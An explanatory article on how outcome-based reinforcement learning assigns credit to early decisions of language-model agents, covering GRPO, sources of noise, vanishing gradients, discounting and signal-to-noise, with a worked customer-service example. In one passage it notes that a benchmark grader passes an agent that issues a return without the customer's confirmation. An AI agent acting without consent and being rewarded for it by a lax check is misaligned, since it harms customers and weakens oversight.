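# What outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches language-model agents about early decisions in noisy environments

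## How a final score trains an agent over many steps

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions and reading the results. It might search a database, edit a file or write to a customer, then use the result to choose its next action. Late in training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common version, the agent receives only one score per attempt, at the end.

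That leaves the problem of credit assignment, or working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome. The problem gets harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 rounds of action and reply. It cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The model has to learn about all of those rounds from a single score. Early decisions are hard to assess because so much happens between them and the score, some of it by chance.

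### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle requests. A customer wants to exchange a lamp for "the cheaper one", but the shop sells two cheaper lamps. In its first response, the agent can ask which lamp she means or guess. Either way, it then makes about twenty tool calls to look up her account, the order, the stock and the exchange policy, and finally to change the order. When the conversation ends, a program checks the order database against the correct result and records a pass or a fail.

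The lamp example is invented, but its set-up is close to real practice. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated shop and airline help desks with a second language model playing the customer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained agents on those tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They capped conversations at 30 turns, and the average length settled at about 21 to 23 turns. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) tests agents on τ-bench's successor with the same cap.

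An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final result. A *turn* is one model response, usually reasoning plus an action, together with the environment's reply. An *outcome reward* is a single score given at the end of an episode, with no scores for the steps before it.

The *starting model* is the model as it stands when outcome training begins. By then it has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a good deal of deliberate tuning. People sometimes describe behaviour that outcome training leaves alone as "shaped only by pretraining", but they usually mean shaped by everything before outcome training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, then preference tuning against a learned judge of what people like, then reinforcement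 learning against a program that checks results. Zhao and colleagues added a stage of training on about two thousand example conversations before any reinforcement learning. On telephone-company support tasks, which differed from the training data, their largest model's pass rate fell from 24.8% to 19.3% after this stage and rose to 28.3% after outcome training.

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as asking before a risky step. Models' dispositions differ a lot. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial models through 100 sessions each of office tasks with incomplete instructions, and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Two developers could therefore start the same outcome training with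 agents that behave very differently at turn 1.

### The policy gradient

At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Its weights, written θ, fix those probabilities, and the resulting rule for acting is the policy, π. Training tries to raise the expected reward, J. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of methods called REINFORCE that follow this direction using only sampled experience. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, later showed how to write the gradient with an advantage function:

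$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,u_t\Big], \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here *s_t* is everything the agent has seen by turn *t*, *a_t* is its response, and *T* is the number of turns. The term *u_t*, the gradient of the response's log-probability, is the change to the weights that would make that response more likely in that situation. The formula multiplies this change by the response's advantage, *A_t*, so a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one less likely. It then adds the results over all turns and averages over episodes.

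The update formula has no term for the customer or the database. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not depend on the agent's parameters θ, so their derivatives are zero. Trainers therefore exclude the text of tool results and user messages from the update, as Zhao and colleagues did. But the replies still affect how an episode ends, so luck affects the update through the reward.

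The *advantage* of an action is the expected outcome after taking it minus the average expected outcome over the actions the agent might have taken at that point. Suppose the agent asks about the lamp half the time and guesses the other half, and it passes 70% of episodes when it asks and 50% when it guesses. Its average is 60%, so asking has an advantage of +0.10 and guessing has an advantage of −0.10.

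The simplest form of REINFORCE uses the raw reward as *A* in the formula. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0, the update raises the probability of every action in a passing episode, including the bad ones, and failing episodes produce no update. These updates are correct on average, because better actions appear in more passing episodes, but they are very noisy. Subtracting a *baseline* from the reward reduces the noise. The baseline is a number that does not depend on the action, such as the average pass rate.

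Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so that making one likelier makes others less likely:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A baseline multiplies this sum, which is zero, so it changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its expected value. Suppose an agent passes a task 75% of the time, and one of its choices is between two equally likely options that don't affect the result. The true gradient for that choice is zero. With raw rewards, three episodes in four still deliver a push of size 1 toward whichever option the agent picked. With a baseline of 0.75, those three pushes shrink to 0.25 and the failing episode delivers a push of 0.75 away from the option picked, which cuts the variance to a quarter.

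### One update from eight episodes

The best simple baseline would be the agent's expected reward from its exact situation at each turn. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate it, and the critic is often about as large as the agent itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The trainer runs several episodes from the same prompt and scores each one against the group:

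$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the shop's agent attempts the lamp request eight times, the group size Zhao and colleagues used, and passes three times. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 for each pass and (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77 for each fail.

| Episode | Turn 1 | Result | Reward | Weight on every token |
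|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks | pass | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | asks | fail | 0 | −0.77 |
| 3 | asks | pass | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | asks | fail | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | guesses | pass | 1 | +1.29 |
| 6 | guesses | fail | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | guesses | fail | 0 | −0.77 |
| 8 | guesses | fail | 0 | −0.77 |

In episode 1, the question at turn 1, a pointless second stock lookup at turn 9 and the order change at the end all get the same weight of +1.29. If the agent in episode 4 asked an equally good question but then typed the wrong item number at turn 18, both the question and the typing error get −0.77. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, describe how current training methods for long-running search agents also apply one advantage per episode uniformly to every token the model generated. *T2SPO* (2026) gives a shopping example, in which a good result reinforces a redundant search as much as the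 purchase that follows it.

Training can still learn about turn 1 this way because it compares results across episodes. If the four questions count as the same action, the weights for asking add up to about +1.0, from two passes and two fails. The weights for guessing add up to about −1.0, from one pass and three fails, so the update makes asking more likely. But a single timeout of the stock tool in episode 3 would have cancelled this effect by turning that pass into a fail. Asking and guessing would then each have one pass and three fails, and the total weight for each would be exactly zero.

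The name "advantage" hides a gap here. The true advantage of asking was +0.10, while GRPO gave individual questions either +1.29 or −0.77, depending on how the rest of the conversation went. Averaged over enough groups, the pushes do line up with the true gradient for that prompt, apart from scaling. In a single episode the weight mostly reflects the other twenty turns. (Methods that give each turn its own weight exist, and a later section covers them.)

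In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) express the update for pass/fail rewards as the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between two averages, the mean log-probability gradient of the passing attempts minus that of the failing ones. When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero, and so is the update. This is common even for an agent that passes a task 90% of the time, which produces a unanimous group of eight in about 43% of cases. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of such groups produced no update.

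Popular variants change the scaling. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every attempt got the same score. The original GRPO formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a long conversation counts for less than a token in a short one with the same result. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias. Within one episode, all tokens have equal weight, though *ProAS* (2026) notes that this is strictly true only while the model being updated is still the one that produced the episodes. After that, corrections for the drift between the two can scale tokens differently, but they contain no information about which turn mattered.

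### Where the randomness comes from

Luck can enter an episode from four places outside the agent: its tools, its user, the wider environment and the grader. A group-relative update compares episodes within a group, so luck matters when it differs between them. For example, if a group consists of eight attempts at handling the same customer's order, a tool that always fails on that order hurts all eight alike.

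*Tools* may time out or return partial or wrong results. The database tools in τ-bench are deterministic functions, so the same call on the same data always returns the same result. By contrast, in *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on bank-card calls, a lookup can contradict what the caller said, return several cards or fail.

*Users* vary in what they volunteer and how they put it. In τ-bench, repeated runs of a task differ only because the simulated customer's and the agent's messages are sampled, but that was enough to make results inconsistent. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of passing the same task on all eight tries was about 25%. Simulated customers may not vary the way real ones do, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable stand-ins.

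The *environment* covers whatever changes without the agent or the user causing it. For example, the cheaper lamp sells out between turn 5 and turn 15, or a web page changes its layout. In these cases, the tool works correctly and reports an unfavorable change.

The *grader* can also add noise, especially when it is a language model judging free text. Random grading errors make the whole training signal less clear. A grader can also make the same error every time, which reliably teaches the agent the wrong lesson. For example, the database check in τ-bench always gives the same result for the same final state, but Yao and colleagues point out that it will pass an agent that issues a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy.

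The agent's *own sampling* also adds luck to the outcome. Zhao and colleagues ran their agent at temperature 1.0, so it drew tokens according to the probabilities it had assigned. Training needs this variation, because if all eight episodes opened with a guess, the group would provide no comparison between guessing and asking. But when an episode opens with a question, a slip at turn 18 reduces the credit that question receives as much as a timeout would. Unlike the tool's failures, the agent's slips can become less frequent with training.

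### Does the decision matter, and can training detect it?

How much an early decision affects the outcome depends on both the task and the agent. The *decision effect*, Δ, is the difference in expected outcome between two options, given how the agent behaves afterwards. In the lamp example, it is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Zhang stresses that Δ changes with the alternative action, the later policy, the grader and the treatment of noise. For example, if an agent asks a good question but ignores the answer, Δ is near zero.

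Gulati and colleagues came close to measuring such effects directly. They removed a piece of information from a task's instructions, then supplied it at a chosen point in the episode. On a set of tool-use tasks, agents missing the goal passed at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised that to 78%, close to the 80% that agents reached with full instructions. Supplying it 70% of the way through gave no benefit. When rules or thresholds were missing from the same tasks, agents scored 12%, the same as with full instructions, so asking about them early would not have helped. The groups were small, between 5 and 28 pairings of task and model. The experimenters also supplied the information themselves, so the figures measure the value of having it, not the effect of asking for it. The results are still good evidence that some early decisions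 matter a great deal and others hardly at all.

Whether training can detect an early decision's effect on the final score depends on how often the starting model tries both options, how many episodes the trainer can run, and how much the rest of the episode changes the score. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) distinguishes turns that can change the distribution of outcomes from *routine turns*, where every available action leaves that distribution the same. Under GRPO, routine turns contribute nothing to the average gradient, but they get the same weight as other turns in each sampled episode, which lowers the update's signal-to-noise ratio.

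If an agent's rate of asking has not changed after a long training run, asking may therefore make no difference, or it may make a large difference that the updates did not reflect. Measuring Δ outside training, by forcing the agent to ask in one batch of episodes and to guess in another, would show which is true. For a gap as large as the lamp's 20 points, a hundred episodes in each batch would usually be enough.

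## Why the average gradient on an early decision shrinks

Averaged over enough episodes, the effects of luck cancel out and the policy-gradient update approaches the expected gradient. For an early decision, the expected gradient can be close to zero. In that case, more episodes give a more precise estimate of a gradient that barely changes the model. The gradient is small partly because of the agent and its task, and partly because of the training settings.

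### A choice between two options

Take the lamp request again, and let *p* be the probability that the agent asks at turn 1. The model computes a number for each option, its *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. Training moves the logits, so it helps to work with the log-odds of asking, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at even odds. If the agent passes with probability *q*<sub>ask</sub> after asking and *q*<sub>guess</sub> after guessing, its expected reward is

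$$J = p\,q_{\text{ask}} + (1-p)\,q_{\text{guess}} = q_{\text{guess}} + p\,\Delta$$

The derivative of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

This calculation holds the agent's later behaviour fixed. The policy-gradient formula also gives *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. Asking has advantage (1 − *p*)Δ and guessing has advantage −*p*Δ, and the gradient is the sum of these advantages, each weighted by the action's probability and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to *z*. In the lamp example, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

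*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) derives a version for bandits, which are repeated one-step choices with random rewards, with any number of options. The best option's logit rises on average by the product of the learning rate, that option's probability, and the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to that option. With two options the shortfall is (1 − *p*)Δ, which gives the same product as before, *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, multiplied by the learning rate.

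In a language model, *z* depends on billions of weights. By the chain rule, this decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*)Δ times the gradient of *z* with respect to those weights to the expected update, so the contribution is tiny when *p*(1 − *p*)Δ is tiny. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't increase an early decision's contribution relative to later ones, because it scales every turn of an episode by the same amount.

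### Options the agent almost never tries

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If asking is the better option, a small gradient near *p* = 1 is harmless because the agent already asks. Near *p* = 0, the agent almost always makes the worse choice, and training does little to correct it. In the table, Δ stays at 0.2 and only how often the agent asks at the start of training varies.

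| Chance of asking at the start | Expected gradient | Groups of eight with no question | Relative training time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.4% | none |
| 10% | 0.018 | 43% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 92% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 99% | 76 |

The last column assumes small steps along the exact gradient of the log-odds, so a rare option would be slow to spread even without noise. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a related bound for exact gradients. After *t* steps, the shortfall is at most 5/(*tc*²), where *c* is the lowest probability the best option has had so far. This bound is 2,500 times larger for *c* = 0.01 than for *c* = 0.5, but it covers the worst case, and the times in the table grow only about as fast as 1/*p*.

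Lattimore's algorithm starts with all options equally likely, but language-model agents often start with very unequal probabilities. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in the 100 office sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran, which is consistent with a true asking rate of anywhere from zero to about 3%. If the rate were exactly zero, the gradient would also be zero, however useful asking was.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for whole responses. For a given prompt, they bounded the size of the expected gradient by a multiple of the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. If a model's responses to a prompt all get about the same bad score, the expected gradient is therefore close to zero, and reinforcement learning can barely improve them. The result also covers proximal policy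 optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute little compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, and reinforcement learning had little effect on the scores for those prompts. Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature and rewarding varied output did not fix the problem. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on worked examples for 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

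They doubted that near-certain choices would be much of a problem for language models, since a model's output distribution is rarely close to deterministic. That is reasonable for wording, but an agent can phrase its guess in many ways and still almost never ask a question, and *p* here is the total probability of every phrasing of that question. Their experiments also used small models (GPT-2 and T5-base) and single responses. In a long episode, a faulty tool can make the scores vary widely even when an early choice has no effect, so a wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee a gradient on any particular turn.

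### An environment that forgets

Even when the agent tries both options equally often, the effect of its choice may fade before the episode ends. Suppose that at turn 1 the agent can either refresh the shop's stock list or rely on an old copy. Refreshing puts the task in a good state, and relying on the old copy puts it in a bad one. On each later turn, the state flips with probability 0.05, because an accurate list goes out of date or a background job repairs a stale one. The agent passes with probability 0.75 if the final state is good and 0.25 if it is bad.

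Let *g* be the probability that the state is good. One turn later it is

$$g' = 0.95\,g + 0.05\,(1-g) = 0.05 + 0.9\,g$$

Now compare two episodes, one with a good start and one with a bad start. The constant 0.05 is the same for both, so the gap between their values of *g* shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each turn. After *k* turns the decision effect is

$$\Delta = (0.75 - 0.25)\times 0.9^k = 0.5 \times 0.9^k$$

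This gives 0.5 with no turns in between, 0.061 after 20 turns and 0.0074 after 40. The state flips only once on average in 20 turns, but the effect still falls by about 88%. After those 20 turns, an agent that started in the good state is in the good state 56% of the time, compared with 44% for one that started in the bad state. If the agent is equally likely to make either first choice, the expected gradient on that choice falls from 0.125 to 0.015 after 20 turns and 0.0018 after 40.

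Information theory has a general form of this argument, the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose an early action *U* can affect the result *Y* only through some intermediate state *X*. Then *Y* carries no more information about *U* than *X* does:

$$I(U;Y) \le I(U;X)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey stronger versions of the data-processing inequality, which bound how quickly information is lost. They measure the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a binary state flips with probability δ at each step, each step multiplies that distance by |1 − 2δ| and mutual information by at most (1 − 2δ)².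 With δ = 0.05, the factors are 0.9 and 0.81.

The first factor limits Δ directly. When the score is a pass or a fail that depends on the final state, an early choice can't change the pass rate by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of final states its options lead to. If every turn multiplies that distance by at most η < 1, Δ after *k* turns is at most η^*k*.

The "state" in this argument must include everything that could preserve information about the early choice, including a language-model agent's transcript. An agent that sees its whole history still has an exact copy of turn 1 at turn 20, and that copy never changes. In the stock-list example, the effect of the early choice fades because nothing the agent does later depends on how it started. Exponential decay therefore depends on the task and the agent, and doesn't occur in every long episode.

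### How much the score reveals about an action

Credit assignment can be hard even when every step has a nonzero reward, although people often blame the difficulty on sparse rewards, which are zero at most steps. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) gives a simple example. If the same constant is added to the reward at every step of a sparse task, the rewards are no longer sparse, but the best policy is the same and the agent has no more information about which steps mattered.

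They propose to measure the information that actions carry about the later return:

$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

*Z* is the total reward from that point on, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the distribution of *Z* after a particular action differs from its distribution averaged over the agent's actions. The quantity compares whole distributions, whereas the advantage compares only their averages. Arumugam and colleagues call a task *information-sparse* if the quantity stays below a small threshold for every policy the agent might start with.

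For pass/fail scores this connects closely to the gradient formula. If *m* is the overall pass rate and the effect is small, the information about a two-way choice is roughly

$$I \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{2\ln 2 \; m(1-m)} \text{ bits}$$

The lamp question yields about 0.03 bits of information. The stock-list choice yields about 0.003 bits after 20 turns and 0.00004 after 40. Because the decision effect, Δ, is squared, an eightfold fall in Δ reduces the information nearly seventyfold, which is why the noise described in the next section is so damaging.

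Under this measure, a task's difficulty also depends on the agent. One starting model may ask half the time and another almost never, and for the second model the same task carries much less information about asking. The measure can mislead about a single early decision because it averages over all the situations the agent visits, so a decisive first turn followed by twenty pointless lookups gets a low average. Arumugam and colleagues present the measure as theory and leave open how a training algorithm should use it.

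### Early effects that last

Some early decisions affect the result as much in a long episode as in a short one. If the state in the stock-list example could never flip, Δ would be 0.5 whether the episode lasted 20 turns or 400. Irreversible actions, such as canceling the wrong order or deleting the only copy of a file, work the same way because they settle part of the result, whatever the environment does next.

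An agent's own actions can also preserve the effect of an early decision. Suppose an agent wrongly notes at turn 1 that the customer wants the brass lamp. It rereads that note before every later response, so it checks the lamp's stock, looks up its return policy and finally orders it. Random changes in the shop don't erase the effect of the mistake, because the agent keeps acting on the note. This is consistent with the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, in which supplying a missing goal 70% of the way through an episode no longer helped, apparently because the agents had already taken too many wrong steps.

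Compounding errors can even make the effect of an early decision grow. If an agent with a sound plan makes a fatal mistake on 1% of turns, and an agent with a confused plan makes one on 5%, the difference in their pass rates after *k* turns is 0.99^*k* − 0.95^*k*. This difference is 0.18 after 5 turns, 0.46 after 20 and 0.54 after 40. It then starts to fall, as more runs with the sound plan also hit a fatal mistake, but it is still 0.36 after 100 turns.

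In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that a single turn can greatly change an agent's chance of success. They point out that a search agent is much more likely to answer correctly after a successful search, while a failed one can sharply reduce its chances. In a multi-turn search task, they grouped episodes by identical observations and estimated the chance of success from each point. The gap between that chance and the chance at the start could become large as they allowed more turns. This gap doesn't measure Δ, because luck in the search results also affects it, but it is evidence against the idea that outcomes in long episodes depend only on the last few turns.

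The first decision does have one advantage, which is that training includes more examples of it, all else equal. Every episode from a prompt includes turn 1, whereas a particular situation at turn 15 may come up in only a few of them.

### Repair and follow-through

The stock-list example used the same probability for both kinds of flip. More generally, let a good state turn bad with probability *a* per turn and a bad one turn good with probability *b*. The gap between a good and a bad start then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *a* − *b* each turn. Now let *b* be the agent's own work: it notices that the stock list is stale and fetches a new one. With *a* fixed at 0.05, 20 turns give these results:

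| Chance of repair per turn | Pass rate, good start | Pass rate, bad start | Decision effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 0.179 |
| 0.05 | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0.061 |
| 0.15 | 62.6% | 62.1% | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 66.6% | 0.0004 |

The ability to repair mistakes helps an agent after any start, but it helps more after a bad one. The agent therefore has less reason to avoid a bad start, and outcome training pushes it less to do so. Because Δ depends on the later policy, as Zhang stresses, the smaller gradient is correct with respect to the reward. But a pass/fail reward doesn't count the downsides of repair, such as ten extra tool calls or a customer having to explain herself twice. If training improves the agent's repairs, it also gradually weakens the signal for careful first steps.

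Mistakes in later steps also shrink Δ. Suppose asking always identifies the right lamp and guessing identifies it half the time, and that the agent must then get 20 more steps right. If it gets each one right with probability 0.9, Δ is 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.061, the same as in the forgetful shop. At 0.99 per step, Δ is 0.41. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents in training: a good early action may score zero because the agent hasn't yet learned the later turns. Its method trains the last turn first and works backwards.

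Improvement on the later turns can therefore raise or lower the benefit of a good start. The benefit grows as the agent executes its plan more reliably and shrinks as it repairs its plan more reliably.

### Discounting

Training settings can shrink the gradient on an early decision further. The first two, discounting and the λ of advantage estimation, apply mainly to methods other than GRPO, because standard multi-turn GRPO uses no discount and no critic. Truncated histories and identical scores affect GRPO too.

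Discounting multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, once for every step between an action and the reward. With γ = 0.95 applied per turn, a final score has 36% of its full weight for a decision made 20 turns earlier and 13% for one made 40 turns earlier. Jiang and colleagues note that training with automatically checked outcomes typically uses γ = 1, which means no discount. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains that multi-turn GRPO has no discount because it treats the whole interaction as a single action, which leaves no steps to discount between.

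Some group-based methods do discount rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies γ turn by turn and describes choosing the right γ as crucial to the result. GiGPO, which compares steps from different attempts that reach the same state, uses a default γ of 0.95.

Discounting scales Δ down and also penalizes the extra turn needed to ask about the lamp. If the score comes 20 turns after a guess but 21 turns after a question, then with γ = 0.95 the effect of asking falls from 0.20 to 0.70 × 0.95²¹ − 0.50 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.06. A question that raised the pass rate only from 50% to 52% would lower the expected discounted reward.

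*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how discounting affects task completion on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated phone apps. Its method adds rewards for partial progress to the final score. Removing discounting by changing γ from 0.95 to 1 raised the share of tasks completed by about 3 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 points at 9 billion and 13 points at 35 billion. With GiGPO, the same change raised completion from 57% to 74% for the largest model but made almost no difference for the smallest.

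Ma and colleagues trace the loss to a "length tax". Among successful attempts at the same task, the shortest gets the most credit, so the model learns to take fewer turns. With γ = 0.95, episodes from their 4- and 9-billion-parameter models were 9% and 20% shorter than with GRPO, and the losses were mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps. The experiment shows that discounting can hurt performance, but it doesn't separate the effect of weaker credit for early turns from the effect of favoring short episodes.

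A preference for short episodes is useful when doing a task well means using fewer turns. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a reply of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Lower values of γ pushed the model towards the roughly 5.6 turns that binary search needs. The preference is less suited to AppWorld, where a hard task may require forty turns.

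### The λ of generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually trains a critic, *V*, and computes advantages from its estimates by *generalized advantage estimation*:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t - V(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Each δ is the reward at one step plus the change in the critic's estimate. λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later δs get. An outcome reward enters only the last δ, so its weight in the advantage of an early step is close to λ raised to the number of steps in between. *VAPO* (2025) calculates the usual case of λ = 0.95 and 100 steps, where the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

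A step here is normally one token, so 100 steps may be only a few sentences. If each step were a whole turn, the weight over 20 turns would be 0.36. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats turns as steps and reports that tuning γ and λ in this setup consistently improved results.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) diagnosed this decay a month before *VAPO*, in models that write long chains of reasoning about mathematics problems. The critic's training targets used the same λ, so at early tokens they contained almost none of the real score and consisted mostly of the critic's own guesses. The critic also started as a copy of a reward model, which tends to score unfinished answers low. As a result, the earliest tokens got advantages that were too high, which pushed the model strongly in the wrong direction, and its responses became much shorter.

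The remedy was to pretrain the critic on responses from a fixed model and set λ = 1 for the critic while keeping a lower value for the agent. A model trained with ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from a selective American mathematics competition, while one trained with the corrected version solved 41.9%.

λ differs from a discount in an important way. If the critic is accurate, its estimate rises as soon as the agent asks the right question, and the advantage registers the benefit without waiting for the final score. With a perfect critic and no discount, the expected advantage is correct for any λ. A low λ therefore replaces dependence on the final score with dependence on the critic, and the early signal disappears only if the critic hasn't learned it.

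Giving the final score full weight can lower accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied λ for the agent, accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1. They attribute the drop to variance. *VAPO* instead sets the agent's λ to 1 − 1/(α*l*) for a response of *l* tokens, where α is a constant. The score's weight at the first token then stays at about e^(−1/α) instead of shrinking as responses get longer.

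GRPO has no critic and no λ, so it credits the first token with the full final score, including any part due to luck.

### Truncated histories

On long tasks, an agent's full history often doesn't fit in its context, so the software around it drops or summarizes old turns. This can affect GRPO as much as any other method. If the customer's answer about the lamp has left the agent's context by turn 15, the order it places at turn 20 can't depend on that answer unless a summary preserved it. The question then loses its value, so Δ falls.

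Truncation can also make different situations look the same, which Li and colleagues call *state aliasing*. Suppose that at turn 12 the agent can no longer see whether it has already asked. Asking would raise the pass rate by 0.2 if it hadn't, and lower it by 0.2 if it had, because the customer would give up. If the two cases are equally common, the expected gradient on asking is zero, although the choice matters in every episode. Li and colleagues point out that the best policy under a truncated view may be worse than the best policy with the full history.

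They also describe a mismatch that arises when the agent acts on a shortened history but the trainer recomputes its token probabilities from the full one. The correction for drift between the old and new model then compares probabilities from different contexts. This biases the gradient, and the bias is larger at later turns, where more history is missing. If instead the agent sees the full history and the trainer cuts the start of a long episode to fit its memory, the tokens at turn 1 get no gradient.

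### Groups with identical scores

A group whose episodes all get the same score produces no GRPO update. Even counting these groups, the expected update with groups of eight is exactly seven-eighths of the true gradient if the trainer subtracts the group's mean score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The update is one-eighth smaller because the mean subtracted from each episode's score includes that score.

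The larger problem is that a prompt with mostly unanimous groups has a small true gradient. Take an agent that passes a task 1% of the time and chooses evenly between two openings. Even if every pass came from the better opening, that opening's pass rate would be only 2%. Δ is therefore at most 0.02, and the expected gradient is at most 0.005. The same limit applies to a task that the agent passes 99% of the time.

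Attempts with the same score can differ in how much progress they made. Ma and colleagues reran each task's checks after every turn and counted how many had passed. Of the groups in which every attempt failed, 54.9% at 4 billion parameters and 38.6% at 9 billion included some attempts that got further than others. The outcome reward gave every attempt in these groups zero. An opening that raises the number of checks an agent passes from one to three has no decision effect under that reward if the agent always fails a fourth check.

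## Why noise hides the gradient that remains

A small expected gradient would still improve an early decision if training could compute it exactly. But each update averages a limited number of episodes, and luck in those episodes pushes the weights in directions unrelated to the expected gradient.

The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the two. For a single weight *k*, Pernot and Retault define it as

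$$\mathrm{SNR}_k = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_k]|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_k]}}$$

where ĝ is the gradient estimated from sampled episodes. For the whole model, they divide the length of the average gradient vector by the square root of the variances added over all weights. Averaging *N* independent episodes doesn't change the numerator but divides the denominator by √*N*, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many episodes.

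### The noise on a single choice

In the lamp example, let *p* again be the probability that the agent asks, and *m* its overall pass rate. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds *z* is 1 − *p* when the agent asks and −*p* when it guesses. This has a mean of zero and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The trainer multiplies it by the reward minus the baseline, which has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). If Δ is small, the two factors are nearly independent, so the standard deviation of their product is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)*m*(1 − *m*)). The expected gradient is *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, so for *N* episodes

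$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{N\,p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}$$

For an agent that asks half the time and passes half the time, the signal-to-noise ratio of one episode is therefore roughly Δ.

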